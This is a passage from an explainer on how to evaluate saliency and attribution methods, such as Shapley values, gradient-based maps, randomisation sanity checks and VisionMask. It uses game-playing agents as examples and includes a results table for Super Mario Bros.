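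The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no concepts, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values. Shapley values can still fail for these concepts, as Létoffé and colleagues showed with a necessary feature that scored zero. But checking directly takes little compute. A researcher can find the necessary concepts among twenty by running the network once on the original values and once with each concept switched, for a total of 21 runs.

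*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features as a group can succeed where scoring them individually fails, even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In the jumping example, the enemy and the pit would score 1 as a group, which correctly reflects that the agent would not jump without them.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones to see whether its saliency maps change. Huber and colleagues later ran this kind of check on Atari agents. It needs no reference set or altered inputs. Adebayo and colleagues also compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels.

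Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison used signed scores or absolute values. With signed scores, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost immediately, but with absolute values the maps remained similar.

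*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using this check to rank methods. Random noise does very well on it because two noisy maps have nothing in common. A faithful map may also correctly stay similar when the later layers are randomized, because any part of an image that the early layers don't use remains irrelevant whatever happens to the later ones.

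They also found that the randomisation check conflicts with another common test. When they covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation's scores matched the changes in the output much better than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients. This test is not a perfect standard either, because the blurred patches can be off-distribution. The randomisation check still gives good reason to reject a map that never changes, but a larger change does not mean the map is better.

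Features that are always zero are another reason for caution. In the key velocity example, the plain gradient's score comes from a random starting weight that training never corrected. Randomising that weight again would change the score, and that change would count in the gradient's favour on the check.

### Choosing criteria for a game-playing agent

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionMask, which trains a second network to highlight the pixels behind an agent's action. The paper sets three criteria for explanations. Faithfulness means that the highlighted features lead the agent to the same action, and that removing them prevents it. Specificity means that only critical features score high, and robustness means that small changes to the input do not change the explanation much.

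They measured faithfulness in three ways: how often the agent chose the same action from the highlighted pixels alone, how its confidence fell as they deleted the highest-scoring pixels, and how it rose as they inserted them. For specificity they used sparseness, or how unequally the scores are spread. For robustness they estimated how fast the map can change as the input changes, shown below as instability. These are some of their results for Super Mario Bros, in per cent:

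| Method | Same action (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Instability (low is good) | Sparseness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 20.4 | 67.6 | 38.0 | 82.3 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 18.9 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| LIME | 78.7 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 55.6 | 21.4 | 68.7 | 65.5 |

VisionMask, RISE and LIME each come first on at least one measure. RISE is the most stable and the least sparse, since it gives nearly every pixel a similar score. VisionMask has the best overall balance, but its training rewards masks that preserve the agent's action, which is almost what the first column measures. The results also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. When Zuo and colleagues replaced them with black instead of the game's background, VisionMask's deletion score improved to 16.8, but its insertion score fell to 51.7.

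A bad explanation can score highly on both sparseness and robustness. A map that highlighted only an irrelevant cloud would be very sparse, and a map that never changed would be perfectly robust. A good explanation can also get a low robustness score. When Mario reaches the edge of a pit and has to jump, the pit may suddenly start to determine the action, and a faithful map should change just as suddenly.
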